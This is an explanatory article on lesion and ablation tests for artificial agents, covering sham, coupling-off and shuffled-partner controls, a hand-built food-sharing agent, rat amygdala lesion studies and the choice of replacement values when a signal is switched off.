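# Lesion tests of what drives an artificial agent's behaviour: sham, coupling-off and shuffled-partner controls

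## What is a lesion test on an artificial agent?

In a lesion test, a researcher disables one internal part of a system and checks whether a particular behaviour disappears. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients and animals stop doing after damage to it. Machine learning researchers usually call the same operation ablation. Lesion tests on artificial agents are used to find out which internal signal produces a behaviour. Watching the behaviour seldom shows this, because programs that work very differently inside can act alike.

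An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into the next action. Most agents also have an internal state, numbers that persist from one step to the next, such as an estimate of remaining energy. A pathway is a specified route inside the agent by which one signal can influence its actions.

One example will serve throughout. Two agents share a small simulated world, and one of them, the finder, comes across food that it can eat or pass to its partner. Each agent has an energy level that falls over time, and its distress is the shortfall below a set level. The finder's policy picks whatever action keeps its own distress low. It also has a pathway that adds the partner's distress to its own, with a weight λ, the coupling strength:

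$$d_{\text{coupled}} = d_{\text{own}} + \lambda \, d_{\text{partner}}$$

If λ is large enough, a partner's hunger worsens the finder's own internal state, and passing the food improves that state more than any other action does. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built an agent of this kind and ran the sham, coupling-off and shuffled-partner lesions on it. The lesions test whether the finder passes food because the partner's hunger affects its internal state or for some other reason.

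### Why a correlation is not enough

The easiest check is to log the partner-distress signal and see whether the finder passes food when the signal is high. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, treats finding such a correlation as the typical first step, and interfering with the system as the step that confirms a cause.

A third factor can drive both the signal and the action. Suppose the finder eats until it is full, which takes ten steps, and then drops the leftovers on the partner's side. By then the partner has gone ten steps without food. Its hunger signal and the finder's passing rise together because both depend on elapsed time, even though the signal doesn't cause the passing. More logging of the same kind would only strengthen the correlation. Cutting the pathway that carries the signal would show that the finder doesn't depend on it, because the finder would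 still pass food at step ten.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention can show whether changing A changes B, while observation alone can only show whether A goes with B. They also limit what can be concluded from an intervention. If a lesion stops the finder from helping, then this lesion changes helping under the conditions tested. That does not show that the pathway is the only mechanism of helping, or that the result would hold in a different world.

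Signals that are present in a model but have little effect on its behaviour are common enough to measure. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They split the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features and deleted small sets of them while the model judged statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe but not in the model's answer flipped 6% of answers. Deleting an equally small set that weighed heavily in both flipped 13%, a larger set 27%, and random features 1%. The gap was narrower in repeats over five random seeds, at 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only ones, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answers. But deleting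 them changed the probe's reading nearly five times as much as deleting the shared features did, while flipping fewer answers.

It can also be a mistake to dismiss a pathway because probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing some internal elements in the middle layers flipped the model's count, even though probes could read little about the count there.

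### The four conditions

The **intact** agent runs with no intervention. A **sham lesion** runs the lesion procedure without changing the tested pathway's signal. The lesion code reads the partner's distress and writes the same number back. A **coupling-off lesion** stops the partner's state from entering the finder's own regulation, for instance by setting λ to zero. A **shuffled-partner lesion** keeps the pathway active but supplies a signal from another partner or another episode, called the donor.

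The shuffle is included because silencing a pathway removes both the information about this partner and activity that the rest of the agent may need in order to run normally. An example with 100 episodes shows how the conditions separate these two effects. The partner is hungry in 50 episodes and fed in the other 50. The pathway's value is 0.8 for a hungry partner, 0.1 for a fed one, and 0 under a coupling-off lesion. The finder could be wired in three ways, each of which, when intact, passes food in every hungry episode and in no fed one.

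- The finder passes food when the reading exceeds 0.4. Coupling-off ends all passing. If donors come at random from the same 100 episodes, half the readings are high whatever the real partner's state, so the finder passes food in about 25 hungry episodes and about 25 fed ones.
- The finder looks at the partner's bowl and passes food when the bowl is empty, but its passing routine only runs while the pathway reads above zero. Coupling-off again ends all passing. The shuffle changes nothing, since every donor's reading is above zero.
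- The finder looks at the bowl and makes no use of the pathway. Neither lesion has any effect.

The last three columns of the table correspond to these wirings. The figures in brackets are passes in 50 hungry and 50 fed episodes, under the condition named second in each row.

| Contrast | Question it answers | (a) Pathway carries the partner's actual state | (b) Pathway merely has to be active | (c) Pathway is irrelevant |
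|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vs sham | Does the lesion procedure by itself change behaviour? | No change (50, 0) | No change (50, 0) | No change (50, 0) |
| Sham vs coupling-off | Does helping depend on this pathway at all? | Helping stops (0, 0) | Helping stops (0, 0) | No change (50, 0) |
| Sham vs shuffled-partner | Does helping depend on the signal being this partner's? | Passing no longer follows the partner's hunger (25, 25) | No change (50, 0) | No change (50, 0) |
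| Coupling-off vs shuffled-partner | Does a wrong signal have an effect that silence lacks? | Passing returns, often at the wrong time (25, 25) | Helping returns in full (50, 0) | No change (50, 0) |

Coupling-off alone cannot distinguish (a) from (b). The shuffle cannot either if the experimenter counts only total passes, which stay at about 50 in every column. The loss in (a) appears only when the experimenter splits the episodes by the real partner's state.

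Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, ran similar conditions on agents built from language models. The agent had to choose one of six actions, and one field of its prompt held the information that should settle the choice. With the full prompt, two models (gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max) chose correctly every time. With only the surrounding context, accuracy was 3.3%. With a field from a different event, it was 0.8% for one model and 1.7% for the other. Removing the field and replacing it therefore had similar effects on accuracy, but gpt-5.4-mini followed the replacement field in 95.8% of cases, as expected of an agent that acts on the signal's content. The test was easy, however, because the field contained the code of the action to take and the intervention was on the prompt, outside the network.

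### Necessity, sufficiency and when the lesion happens

A pathway is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour when the usual cause is absent. Coupling-off tests necessity. To test sufficiency, an experimenter would write a hungry reading into the pathway while the partner is well fed, and see whether the finder passes food. Neuroscientists similarly test necessity by inactivating a region and sufficiency by stimulating it. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* gives an example of stimulation in which monkeys' judgements of sounds shifted towards the frequency preferred by the cells under the electrode.

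A mechanism can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. A finder that passes food on a high reading or on the sight of an empty bowl has two sufficient routes and no necessary one. Establishing both properties takes two manipulations, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes such a pair on trained agents with a recurrent memory. From a cold start, the agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle into a solution. Injecting the internal state of an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50, and randomising a few key dimensions of the injected state raised it back to about 250. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies a more demanding test of sufficiency to a model of protein sequences, switching off everything except the suspected circuit and checking whether the behaviour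 survives.

The lesion must also remove its target for the test to show whether the agent needs it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction in a model's activity that a probe had used to read a quantity, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every case tested. So if the model's behaviour had survived this lesion, we still couldn't have told whether the model needed the quantity.

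All the lesions described so far are test-time lesions: the experimenter alters a trained agent and does not change its parameters afterwards. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) silenced every neuron and every connection in turn in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, keeping all weights fixed. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) also applies its lesions only after training. A retraining control tests whether helping develops without the pathway. The experimenter either trains an agent without the pathway or trains it further after the cut. A finder that now depends entirely on the pathway might still have learned to watch the bowl if the pathway had never existed.

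### The design in rats

Biologists used most of this design to study social behaviour well before anyone applied it to artificial agents. Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, put pairs of rats into two facing T-shaped mazes. One rat, the actor, chose between two compartments. Both gave the actor the same food, but only one also fed the rat opposite. Healthy actors chose the mutual reward more often than chance.

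Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues then tested whether this preference needs the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps attach value to cues (*Basolateral amygdala lesions abolish mutual reward preferences in rats*, 2016). They injected a nerve-cell toxin into the region in one group of actors. A sham group had the same operation, with the needle lowered to the same coordinates, but received only the salt solution used to dissolve the toxin. Two animals died, which left 12 lesioned and 10 sham rats. Every actor completed 12 sessions opposite a live partner and 12 opposite a toy rat, with 25 free choices in each session. The experimenters did not know which operation each rat had received.

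The toy was the non-social control. Pellets still dropped on the far side of the wall, with the same sound and smell, but no animal was there to eat them. The lesion lowered "both reward" choices opposite a live partner but made no significant difference opposite the toy, and the interaction between lesion and condition was significant (F(1,20) = 8.70, p < .01). The researchers compared each rat's choices in the two conditions and classed five of the ten sham rats as pro-social and none as non-social. Of the twelve lesioned rats, they classed one as pro-social and seven as non-social. In a last test, each actor chose alone between six pellets and three, and both groups preferred six to the same degree. Neuroscientists call it a dissociation when a lesion impairs one behaviour and spares another, and a double dissociation when a second lesion does the reverse. This experiment showed a single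 dissociation, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a general failure to learn about rewards.

Of the controls in the table, the experiment has a sham and something like a coupling-off lesion, but no shuffle. Each actor kept the same partner throughout, and no condition gave it another rat's signals. So the result doesn't show whether the amygdala carries information about the partner's actual state or merely has to be working for rats to respond to company. The behaviour is itself ambiguous because, as *Exploring rodent prosociality* points out, the "both reward" choice also lets the actor eat alongside another rat.

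The actors also faced the partner task only after surgery, ten days of recovery and four retraining sessions. The lesioned rats failed to form a preference, but nobody had measured their preferences before surgery, so the study does not show that the lesion abolished one, as its title says. This makes the study closer to a retraining control than to a test-time lesion. *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* describes a way to avoid this problem in monkeys by testing the same animals before and after the lesion, with a measuring cylinder in the partner's place as the non-social control. Later work in the rat laboratory suggests that the non-social condition should not be treated as inert. In *5-HT1A receptor agonism in the basolateral amygdala increases mutual-reward choices in rats*, Schönfeld, Schäble and colleagues (2020) injected a drug that acts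 on serotonin receptors into the same region. It raised "both reward" choices opposite a partner but lowered them opposite a toy.

### What the sham is for

A lesioned rat has also gone through anaesthesia, an opened skull, a needle track, painkillers and convalescence, any of which might change its behaviour, so a sham operation has to account for them all. Forcelli, Kalikhman and Gale (2013), in *Delayed Effect of Craniotomy on Experimental Seizures in Rats*, opened the skull without piercing the membrane over the brain. That alone made drug-induced seizures milder three, six and ten days later, compared with rats that had anaesthesia and surgery but kept their skulls whole. Gribovskaya, Adzhemian and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Craniotomy and Traumatic Brain Injury in Experimental Models*, review experiments with three groups (untouched, sham and brain-injured).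 In one of these, the sham mice had a smaller amygdala than the untouched mice. Gribovskaya and colleagues conclude that sham surgery is not biologically neutral and recommend an untouched group beside the sham, which is the intact-versus-sham contrast in the table. The 2016 rat study had no untouched group, although its sham rats did show the preference that unoperated rats had shown a year earlier.

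Almost none of this has a counterpart in software. A program has no wound and needs no recovery. The experimenter can copy one agent and run a copy through each of the four conditions from the same starting state, which removes the chance differences found between groups of animals. The lesion code can still disturb an agent by accident, for example by rounding a number, using up a random draw or writing to the wrong variable. A sham that writes the original value back will catch many of these faults. It will not show whether equal damage elsewhere in the agent would have stopped the helping just as well. That requires a matched random lesion, which is a real lesion of the same size applied to other components.

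## How do the three conditions work in an agent small enough to check by hand?

The food-sharing agent in Sanyal's *Prosociality by Coupling* is small enough that a reader can predict its choices with pencil and paper. Sanyal wrote its rules by hand, set the coupling strength and gave it a passive partner that gets hungry and waits. The tasks contain no chance events, so the same agent in the same starting state always does the same thing. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) had earlier presented a food-sharing problem for agents that learn by training, and Sanyal's version replaces the training with fixed rules.

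In an agent small enough to check by hand, we can see exactly what each lesion does and how much of its result can follow from the wiring alone, before running the experiment.

### From hunger to a choice

With $e$ for an agent's energy and $e^*$ for its set level, the two distress terms are:

$$d_{\text{own}} = \max(0,\ e^* - e_{\text{own}}), \qquad d_{\text{partner}} = \max(0,\ e^* - e_{\text{partner}})$$

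Before it acts, the finder predicts both shortfalls for each action open to it and gives each action a score. The barest score of this kind is the coupled distress introduced earlier, with its sign reversed:

$$S(a) = -\,d_{\text{own}}(a) - \lambda\, d_{\text{partner}}(a)$$

Sanyal calls the choice of action self-directed because the planner scores only the finder's own predicted internal state and adds no bonus for the partner's welfare.

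Four routing conditions vary what the finder receives from its partner. In the first, it receives nothing. In the second, it can access its partner's state, but that state does not affect the finder's own regulation (λ = 0). The "affective" condition feeds the partner's distress into the finder's regulation, and the "full" condition combines this coupling with access to the partner's state. The last two conditions produce identical behaviour here because the program gives the finder its partner's true state directly. They could produce different behaviour if the finder had to infer its partner's hunger from appearance.

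The access-only condition tests Sanyal's main claim, that an agent can have full information about another's need and still do nothing about it unless the need also disturbs the agent's own internal balance.

### One choice, added up

In the one-step task the finder holds a piece of food and has two options, EAT and PASS. Let $c$ be the extra distress the finder ends up with if it passes, and $b$ the amount by which passing lowers the partner's distress. Subtracting one score from the other gives

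$$S(\text{PASS}) - S(\text{EAT}) = -c + \lambda b$$

The finder passes when this difference is positive, so it switches from eating to passing at $\lambda^* = c/b$. A finder that loses as much as its partner gains passes only when λ is above 1, while a well-fed finder with a starving partner passes at a much lower λ.

Using an exact solver, Sanyal found that the agent switches from EAT to PASS at a λ of about 0.91 for the default starting state. Sanyal then tested a coupled agent just above the switch, at λ = 0.95. Its PASS-minus-EAT difference is +0.077, against −0.400 for uncoupled and lesioned agents. The uncoupled figure is the finder's own loss from passing, so the coupling adds the difference between the two figures, 0.477.

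| Condition | Finder's own part | Added by coupling | PASS minus EAT | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partner signal | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | EAT |
| Access only | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | EAT |
| Coupled (affective or full), λ = 0.95 | −0.400 | +0.477 | +0.077 | PASS |
| Coupled, sham lesion | −0.400 | +0.477 | +0.077 | PASS |
| Coupled, coupling-off lesion | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | EAT |
| Coupled, shuffled-partner lesion | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 | EAT |

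The figures do not quite fit the bare score. If the coupling's contribution grew in proportion to λ, it would be 0.477 / 0.95, or about 0.50 per unit of λ, and the switch would come at 0.400 / 0.50, or about 0.80, but the solver gives 0.91. Either the full score is nonlinear in λ or the two sets of figures come from different settings. Nonlinearity would not be surprising, because the agent's underlying controller clips several internal quantities to between 0 and 1, and a clipped quantity stops responding once it reaches the limit.

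The tested agent's λ is close to the value at which its choice switches from PASS to EAT. Reducing λ by about 4%, from 0.95 to just under 0.91, causes the switch. A coupling-off lesion removes the whole signal and abolishes helping, but a very slight disturbance of the same pathway would abolish it too. The loss of helping is therefore weak evidence of how much of the signal the finder needed. Testing an agent with λ well above the switch would give a better idea, because the experimenter could weaken the pathway in stages and find the point where passing stops.

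On the other side of the switch, the lesion doesn't change the agent's action, even though the pathway is active. A finder with λ = 0.7 eats both before and after a coupling-off lesion. Before the lesion, its partner's hunger enters its regulation and moves its score towards passing, but not far enough to make it pass. An experimenter who logged only actions would classify the pathway as irrelevant and group this agent with one that has no coupling at all. The scores would distinguish the two, because removing the coupling widens the gap between EAT and PASS in the coupled agent.

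### The corridor, and what hunger does to helping

The one-step task reduces to an inequality. In Sanyal's second task, set in a corridor, the finder has to fetch food, carry it to the partner and pass it on. The partner's distress falls only after the food is passed on, so coupling can produce help only if the planner looks far enough ahead to predict that relief.

The coupled agents fetched, carried and passed the food. Agents with access to the partner's state but no coupling behaved as they would have without that access. Agents still helped after the sham lesion, but not after the coupling-off or shuffled-partner lesions. Sanyal reports a latency of 9 steps with coupling and 18 without. The 18 is best read as the measure's upper limit, not as a sign that uncoupled agents help at half the speed, because an agent that never passes food has no latency in the ordinary sense.

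Sanyal also varied the coupling strength together with the metabolic load, the rate at which staying alive uses up energy. Helping appeared in one region, at low load, and failed at medium and high load. The sweep showed no clear optimum at intermediate coupling, even though too little coupling could leave the partner hungry and too much could ruin the finder.

The distress equation suggests one reason. Suppose the set level is 0.7, a piece of food is worth 0.3 and λ is 0.95. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

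- At low load, the finder would end the trip with an energy of 0.65 if it gave the food away and 0.95 if it ate it. Eating spares it a distress of only 0.05, because energy above the set level brings no further relief. The partner would go from 0.2 to 0.5, a relief of 0.3, which the coupling turns into 0.285 for the finder. It passes.
- At high load, the finder would end with 0.30 or 0.60. It is now short of energy either way, so giving the food up costs it the full 0.3. The partner's relief is still worth 0.285. The finder eats.

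Once both animals are hungry, the finder's loss equals the partner's gain, so the finder won't pass at any λ below 1, even though the pathway is intact. Sanyal's agents may have failed at higher loads for this reason, or because the help came too late or wasn't enough. Whatever the reason, a lesion can't abolish helping where the intact agent doesn't help. Someone who ran the three conditions only at high load would see the same behaviour in all three and might conclude that the pathway did nothing.

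### Results that the wiring guarantees

The sham changes nothing, while coupling-off and the shuffle both end helping. This appears to match what the contrasts in the first section require of a pathway that carries the partner's actual state, but the agent is simple enough that we can check which of these results could have come out differently.

Coupling-off could not produce a new result, because setting λ to zero makes the coupled agent identical, term for term, to the uncoupled agent. The −0.400 in the table's coupling-off row is the same result as in the access-only row, computed by a different route through the code. Sanyal already had that result from the routing conditions.

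The sham could not either. In a program without chance events, writing a number back where it was has to reproduce the intact run exactly, and the only thing that could break this is a bug. (Whether repeated runs of such a program add any evidence is a matter for the discussion of shams.)

The shuffle looks more independent, since the pathway stays active and the donor's reading may be high. In the earlier example, a finder that passed food whenever the reading exceeded a threshold kept passing under a shuffle, but at the wrong times. Sanyal's finder stopped passing. Planning may explain the difference. A threshold finder reacts to the partner's current hunger, whereas Sanyal's finder compares two predicted futures and passes because the partner's distress is lower in one of them. If a donor's value of 0.5 replaces the partner's distress and stays fixed whichever action the planner is considering,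 then under the bare score it lowers the scores for EAT and PASS by 0.475 each. The difference between them returns to −0.400, as if λ were zero.

A donor with no distress at all would give the same figure. If the substitution works in either of these ways, the shuffle in the one-step task amounts to a second coupling-off lesion, and its result was as certain in advance as the first lesion's. The experimenter's design of the shuffle determines which donor values would abolish helping and which would preserve it.

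Even the main contrast, between access and coupling, depends on how the controller is built. When λ is zero, the score contains no term for the partner, so access to the partner's state cannot affect it. If an engineer gave the same agent the rule "pass whenever the partner is low", access alone would be enough to produce helping. Sanyal therefore presents the claim as a finding about this controller and disclaims any conclusion about empathy, altruism, consciousness or moral status.

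Sanyal is less careful in presenting the agreement among the exact solver, the recorded trajectories, the corridor planner and the lesions as support. All four depend on the same coupling rule, so their agreement is good evidence that the code is consistent but poor evidence for anything further. A computer was needed only for the results that nobody could infer directly from the rule: where the switch occurs, whether the finder completes the whole fetch-and-carry sequence, and how quickly helping stops as the load rises.

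### A lesion of a recurrent loop

The food-sharing agent is built on a controller from Sanyal's *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026), which appeared two months earlier. That paper reports a lesion experiment with the same difficulty and responds to it directly.

The paper compares three hand-built agents that share one method of choosing actions. The baseline is a Request Confirmation Network, a set of small scripts that request sensor readings and wait for them. The second agent adds a feedback loop, so that its response to a stimulus becomes part of its next input and can outlast the stimulus. Sanyal calls the loop an ipsundrum, a term from Nicholas Humphrey, whose theory of sentience centres on such loops. The third agent adds "affect", meaning an internal energy budget with readouts for how good the current state is (valence) and how far it differs from the agent's prediction (arousal). Sanyal does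 not claim that any of the three is conscious.

At the third step of a run, the lesion switched off the loop's feedback and memory. Sanyal added up the agent's salience signal, which registers how strongly a stimulus is affecting it, over the next 150 steps. Compared with a sham at the same step, the lesion reduced this total by 19.12 (20.3%) in the agent with the loop and by 27.62 (27.9%) in the agent with loop and affect. The lesion did not reduce the total in the baseline.

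How much of this could we have worked out beforehand? Leaving aside noise, the clipping of values and some optional terms, and taking the response to be linear, the loop comes down to three lines:

$$N_t = I_t + b + \pi E_{t-1}$$
$$X_t = d\,X_{t-1} + (1-d)\,N_t$$
$$E_t = g h\, X_t$$

Here $N$ is the salience signal, $I$ is the input from the senses, and $b$ is a constant that Sanyal set to 0.5. $X$ is a running average of $N$, and $d$ sets how slowly past values fade from it. $E$ is the feedback signal, and $\pi$, $g$ and $h$ are weights. The loop's gain, $k = \pi g h$, is the share of the signal that returns after each pass around the loop.

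Without a stimulus, the agent settles where $N = b + kN$, so $N = b/(1-k)$. The lesion sets $\pi$ to zero, and $N$ drops to $b$, losing a fraction $k$ of its value.

If the published difference of 19.12 is 20.3% of the total under the sham, that total was about 94.2, which leaves 75.1 for the lesioned agent. This is close to the 75 that the equations predict from 150 steps at 0.5 each. The match suggests that the 20.3% reflects the loop gain, a product of numbers that Sanyal chose, and that a larger gain would have produced a larger lesion effect. The total for the agent with affect is slightly lower, at about 71.4. That agent can also take in negative, beneficial input, which would lower the signal below 0.5.

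In the equations, once $\pi$ is zero, the running average $X$ no longer affects $N$, so switching off the memory as well can't change the measure further. In the experiment, the drop is attributed to the loss of feedback and integration together, but on this measure the loss of feedback accounts for all of it.

Much of the drop may have little to do with persistence after a stimulus. In a separate test, Sanyal exposed each agent to a hazard for one step, removed it and measured how far the salience signal stayed above its resting level. The total excess was about 0.24 for the agent with the loop and 0.15 for the one with affect, far smaller than the drops of 19 and 28. The two tests differ in procedure, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the calculation that the lesion mainly lowers the signal's resting level. Applying the same lesion to an agent that had met no stimulus would settle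 the matter. If the total again fell by about 19, the lesion effect would almost entirely reflect a lower resting level, not after-effects of a stimulus.

The lesion is also guaranteed to have no effect on the baseline, because the baseline has no loop to cut. This result does show that the lesion code doesn't change the rest of the program.

### The circularity objection

Sanyal raises the main objection in the paper itself, which is that cutting the recurrence reduces persistence partly because recurrence is how the program implements persistence. The reply is that the lesion mainly checks the implementation, by confirming that the persistence comes from the loop and not from something else in the code, and that the dissociations among the three agents are more interesting evidence. The loop produces persistence, but caution after a hazard, a steady preference for a scenic route and close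 investigation of surroundings appear only when affect enters the choice of action.

The first part is sound, but it is a weaker claim than the phrase "causal lesion" might suggest. The second part deserves the same scrutiny as the lesion, because Sanyal also wrote the affect terms by hand.

The agents differed most clearly in caution. After the hazard had gone, the agent with affect kept planning to turn rather than advance for about 90 steps, with an interval of 52 to 128 over 20 runs with different random seeds. The other two scored 5, the lowest possible value because the measure uses a five-step window. But Sanyal included a penalty on forward moves that grows with arousal, to link high arousal to avoidance, and only the agent with affect has arousal. It was therefore predictable that only this agent would stay cautious after the hazard had gone, though it was hard to predict for how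 long.

The scenic route test gives weaker evidence. Sanyal let each agent grow familiar with one of two equally safe paths, then measured how far familiarity changed its choice. The shift was 0.07 for the two agents without affect and 0.01 for the agent with it, but the interval around the 0.07 runs from −0.02 to 0.16, which includes zero. The design favours the result here too, because pleasant scenery registers as negative input, and the program sets negative input to zero in the agents without affect. Sanyal accepts that the stable preference reflects this built-in value.

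The last of the three dissociations concerns how much the agents investigate their surroundings. In a world with no rewards, the agent with affect stopped to look around about 31 times in 200 steps, compared with 0.9 times for the comparison agent, though all three agents covered about the same number of viewpoints. The main scoring equation has no term for looking around. The penalty on forward moves could still encourage turning on the spot, but a reader would have had trouble predicting a difference of that size, so running the program contributed more to this finding than to the other two.

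### What running the lesion adds

Lesioning a hand-built agent is useful even though the equations settle so much, because it tests the program that actually runs, which may differ from the one the programmer meant to write.

A planning agent has an internal state and a forward model, a routine its planner uses to predict how the state will change after each action. A mismatch between the two is easy to overlook. Suppose the programmer adds the coupling to the state but forgets to add it to the forward model. The partner's hunger now worsens the finder's state at every step, but the planner predicts no improvement from passing, so the finder never passes. In a lesion test, the experimenter can make the opposite mistake by cutting the coupling in the state but leaving it in the forward model, so the finder still helps. The written equations would be correct in both cases. Sanyal guards against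 this in the February agent by using a single function for the loop in both the live agent and its planner, so that one change reaches both.

A coupling-off lesion could also expose a coding error. If the finder in the one-step task had kept passing food with λ at zero, some other part of the program must have been using the partner's state, perhaps a variable left over from an earlier version. Such errors are realistic in research code. For the April paper, Sanyal reports using generative AI tools to help write code and analysis scripts, while taking responsibility for reviewing the code himself. Because the lesions test the running program, they can reveal an error that a reviewer missed.

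Researchers can also use the small agent to test the lesion method, because its designer knows what drives its behaviour, which is never true of an agent whose pathways came out of training. One researcher could add a second, hidden route from the partner's state to the PASS action, such as a rule that fires only when the partner's energy is close to zero, and give the program to a colleague who knows only the three conditions. If the colleague tested the agent only when the partner was moderately hungry, coupling-off would abolish helping and the colleague would report that helping depends on the coupling. But if the partner were severely hungry, the finder would still pass food through the hidden route with the coupling off.

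## What should replace a pathway's signal when it is switched off?

When a lesion switches off a pathway, the code must still pass a number to the next component. Zero was the obvious choice in Sanyal's food-sharing agent, because a partner in no distress produces a reading of zero and the finder's rules already cover that case. Zero rarely has such a meaning inside a trained network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral level.

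### A signal that matters only as a constant

Suppose a pathway carries a signal z that always lies between 4 and 6, and the agent helps whenever z is above 3. The intact agent therefore helps in every episode. If the experimenter sets z to zero, the agent never helps. If the experimenter instead replaces z with its average, 5, or with a value from another episode, z stays above 3 and the agent still helps in every episode.

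An experimenter who tried only zero would report that helping depends on z, while one who tried only the average would report that it doesn't. The agent needs a number above 3 on this pathway, so z is necessary as a constant. But z carries no information about the partner into the decision, because all of its natural values lead to the same action.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a trained system that works much like this. They studied image models that divide a picture into patches and add a few extra slots, called registers, which correspond to no part of the picture and serve as working space. In one model, DINOv3, setting the registers to zero cut image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Filling them with their average, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with another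 image's registers left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%. Classification therefore depends on the registers holding plausible values, but those values don't have to come from the image being classified. The slot in which the model gathers its summary of the whole image does have to hold that image's content. Replacing it with either zeros or its average cut accuracy to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes.

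Swapping in another image's registers was a mild test in DINOv3, because the patch features barely changed (a similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means no change). The registers may hardly vary between images. The older DINOv2 with registers gives better evidence because its patch features changed more, to a similarity of about 0.95. Its accuracy was still 67.8% with another image's registers, against 67.3% intact. Neither model takes actions, so these results apply to agents only by analogy.

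### The main replacement values

Let $z(x)$ be the signal in episode $x$, $\mu$ its average over episodes and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The main choices for the replacement $\tilde z$ are:

$$\text{zero: } \tilde z = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \tilde z = \mu$$

$$\text{noise: } \tilde z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) \qquad\qquad \text{resampled: } \tilde z = z(X')$$

$$\text{optimal: } \tilde z = a^*, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

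Here $X'$ is a donor episode drawn at random, independently of the current one. $M(X)$ is the intact agent's output, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the pathway held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. So $a^*$ is the constant that changes the agent's output least on average.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zeroing a signal from replacing it with its mean by splitting the signal into that mean and a deviation, $z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zeroing the signal removes both parts, whereas replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation.

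The table shows each replacement applied to the threshold agent and to the first finder from the opening section. That finder passes food when its reading exceeds 0.4, and the reading is 0.8 for a hungry partner and 0.1 for a fed one.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Threshold agent: episodes with help, out of 100 | Finder: passes in 50 hungry and 50 fed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | | 100 | (50, 0) |
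| Zero | Does the agent need anything on this pathway, its usual level included? | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Mean | Does the agent need the signal to vary between episodes? | 100 | (50, 50) |
| Noise | Will any values of the usual size and spread do? | about 100 | about (28, 28) |
| Resampled | Does the agent need the value from this episode? | 100 | about (25, 25) |
| Optimal | How well can the agent do with no information from this pathway? | 100 | (0, 0) or (50, 50) |

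The finder's total passes range from 0 to 100 depending on the replacement, but the difference in passes between hungry and fed episodes is 50 in the intact finder and zero under every lesion. *Shannon observables* (2025) gives the general reason by proving that any replacement statistically independent of the input and the outcome removes the same amount of information, whatever value it uses. The replacements differ in how the rest of the agent responds to the value it receives. A measure of how closely helping follows the partner's state is therefore less sensitive to the choice of replacement than a count of helpful acts.

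Replacing a signal with its mean can also give an agent a reading that no partner ever produces. For the finder, that reading is 0.45. It makes the finder pass food every time because the threshold is 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5 the finder would never have passed any.

Two other methods remove only part of the information. The experimenter can add noise to the original signal, or replace it with the signal from a copy of the same episode in which one fact is changed, such as whether the partner is hungry. Researchers call the second method counterfactual ablation.

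### Inputs the agent never met in training

The threshold agent stops helping when the signal is replaced with zero because a later component receives a number outside its usual range, which machine learning researchers call an out-of-distribution input. Training never shaped the network's response to such an input, so the response could be almost anything. If the agent happens to fail, an experimenter can easily misread this as evidence that it depends on the signal's information about the partner.

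In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem for lesions of a model's input, where an experimenter tests how much words matter by removing them from a text and measuring the model's confidence. They imagine a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The experimenter replaces a word with a placeholder that stands for a missing word. The placeholder never occurred in this training, so the model's answer to it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and the settings its designer chose.

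When replacing a signal lowers a given trained model's performance, the replacement certainly caused the fall. Hase and colleagues think the common complaint, that the experimenter can't tell whether missing information or strange input was responsible, misidentifies the problem. The error is to take the result as showing what the model learned from its data. Similarly, zeroing z does stop the threshold agent from helping, but this is no evidence that the agent had learned to respond to the partner.

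To measure the effect, Hase and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks with ten random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways. With BERT on a sentiment task, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did. The same words were missing in both cases, so the gap came from the replacement. As a remedy, they also trained the models on texts with most of the words removed. This raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacements, but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. It also produces a different model from the one the experimenter wanted to explain (a later section deals with retraining after a lesion).

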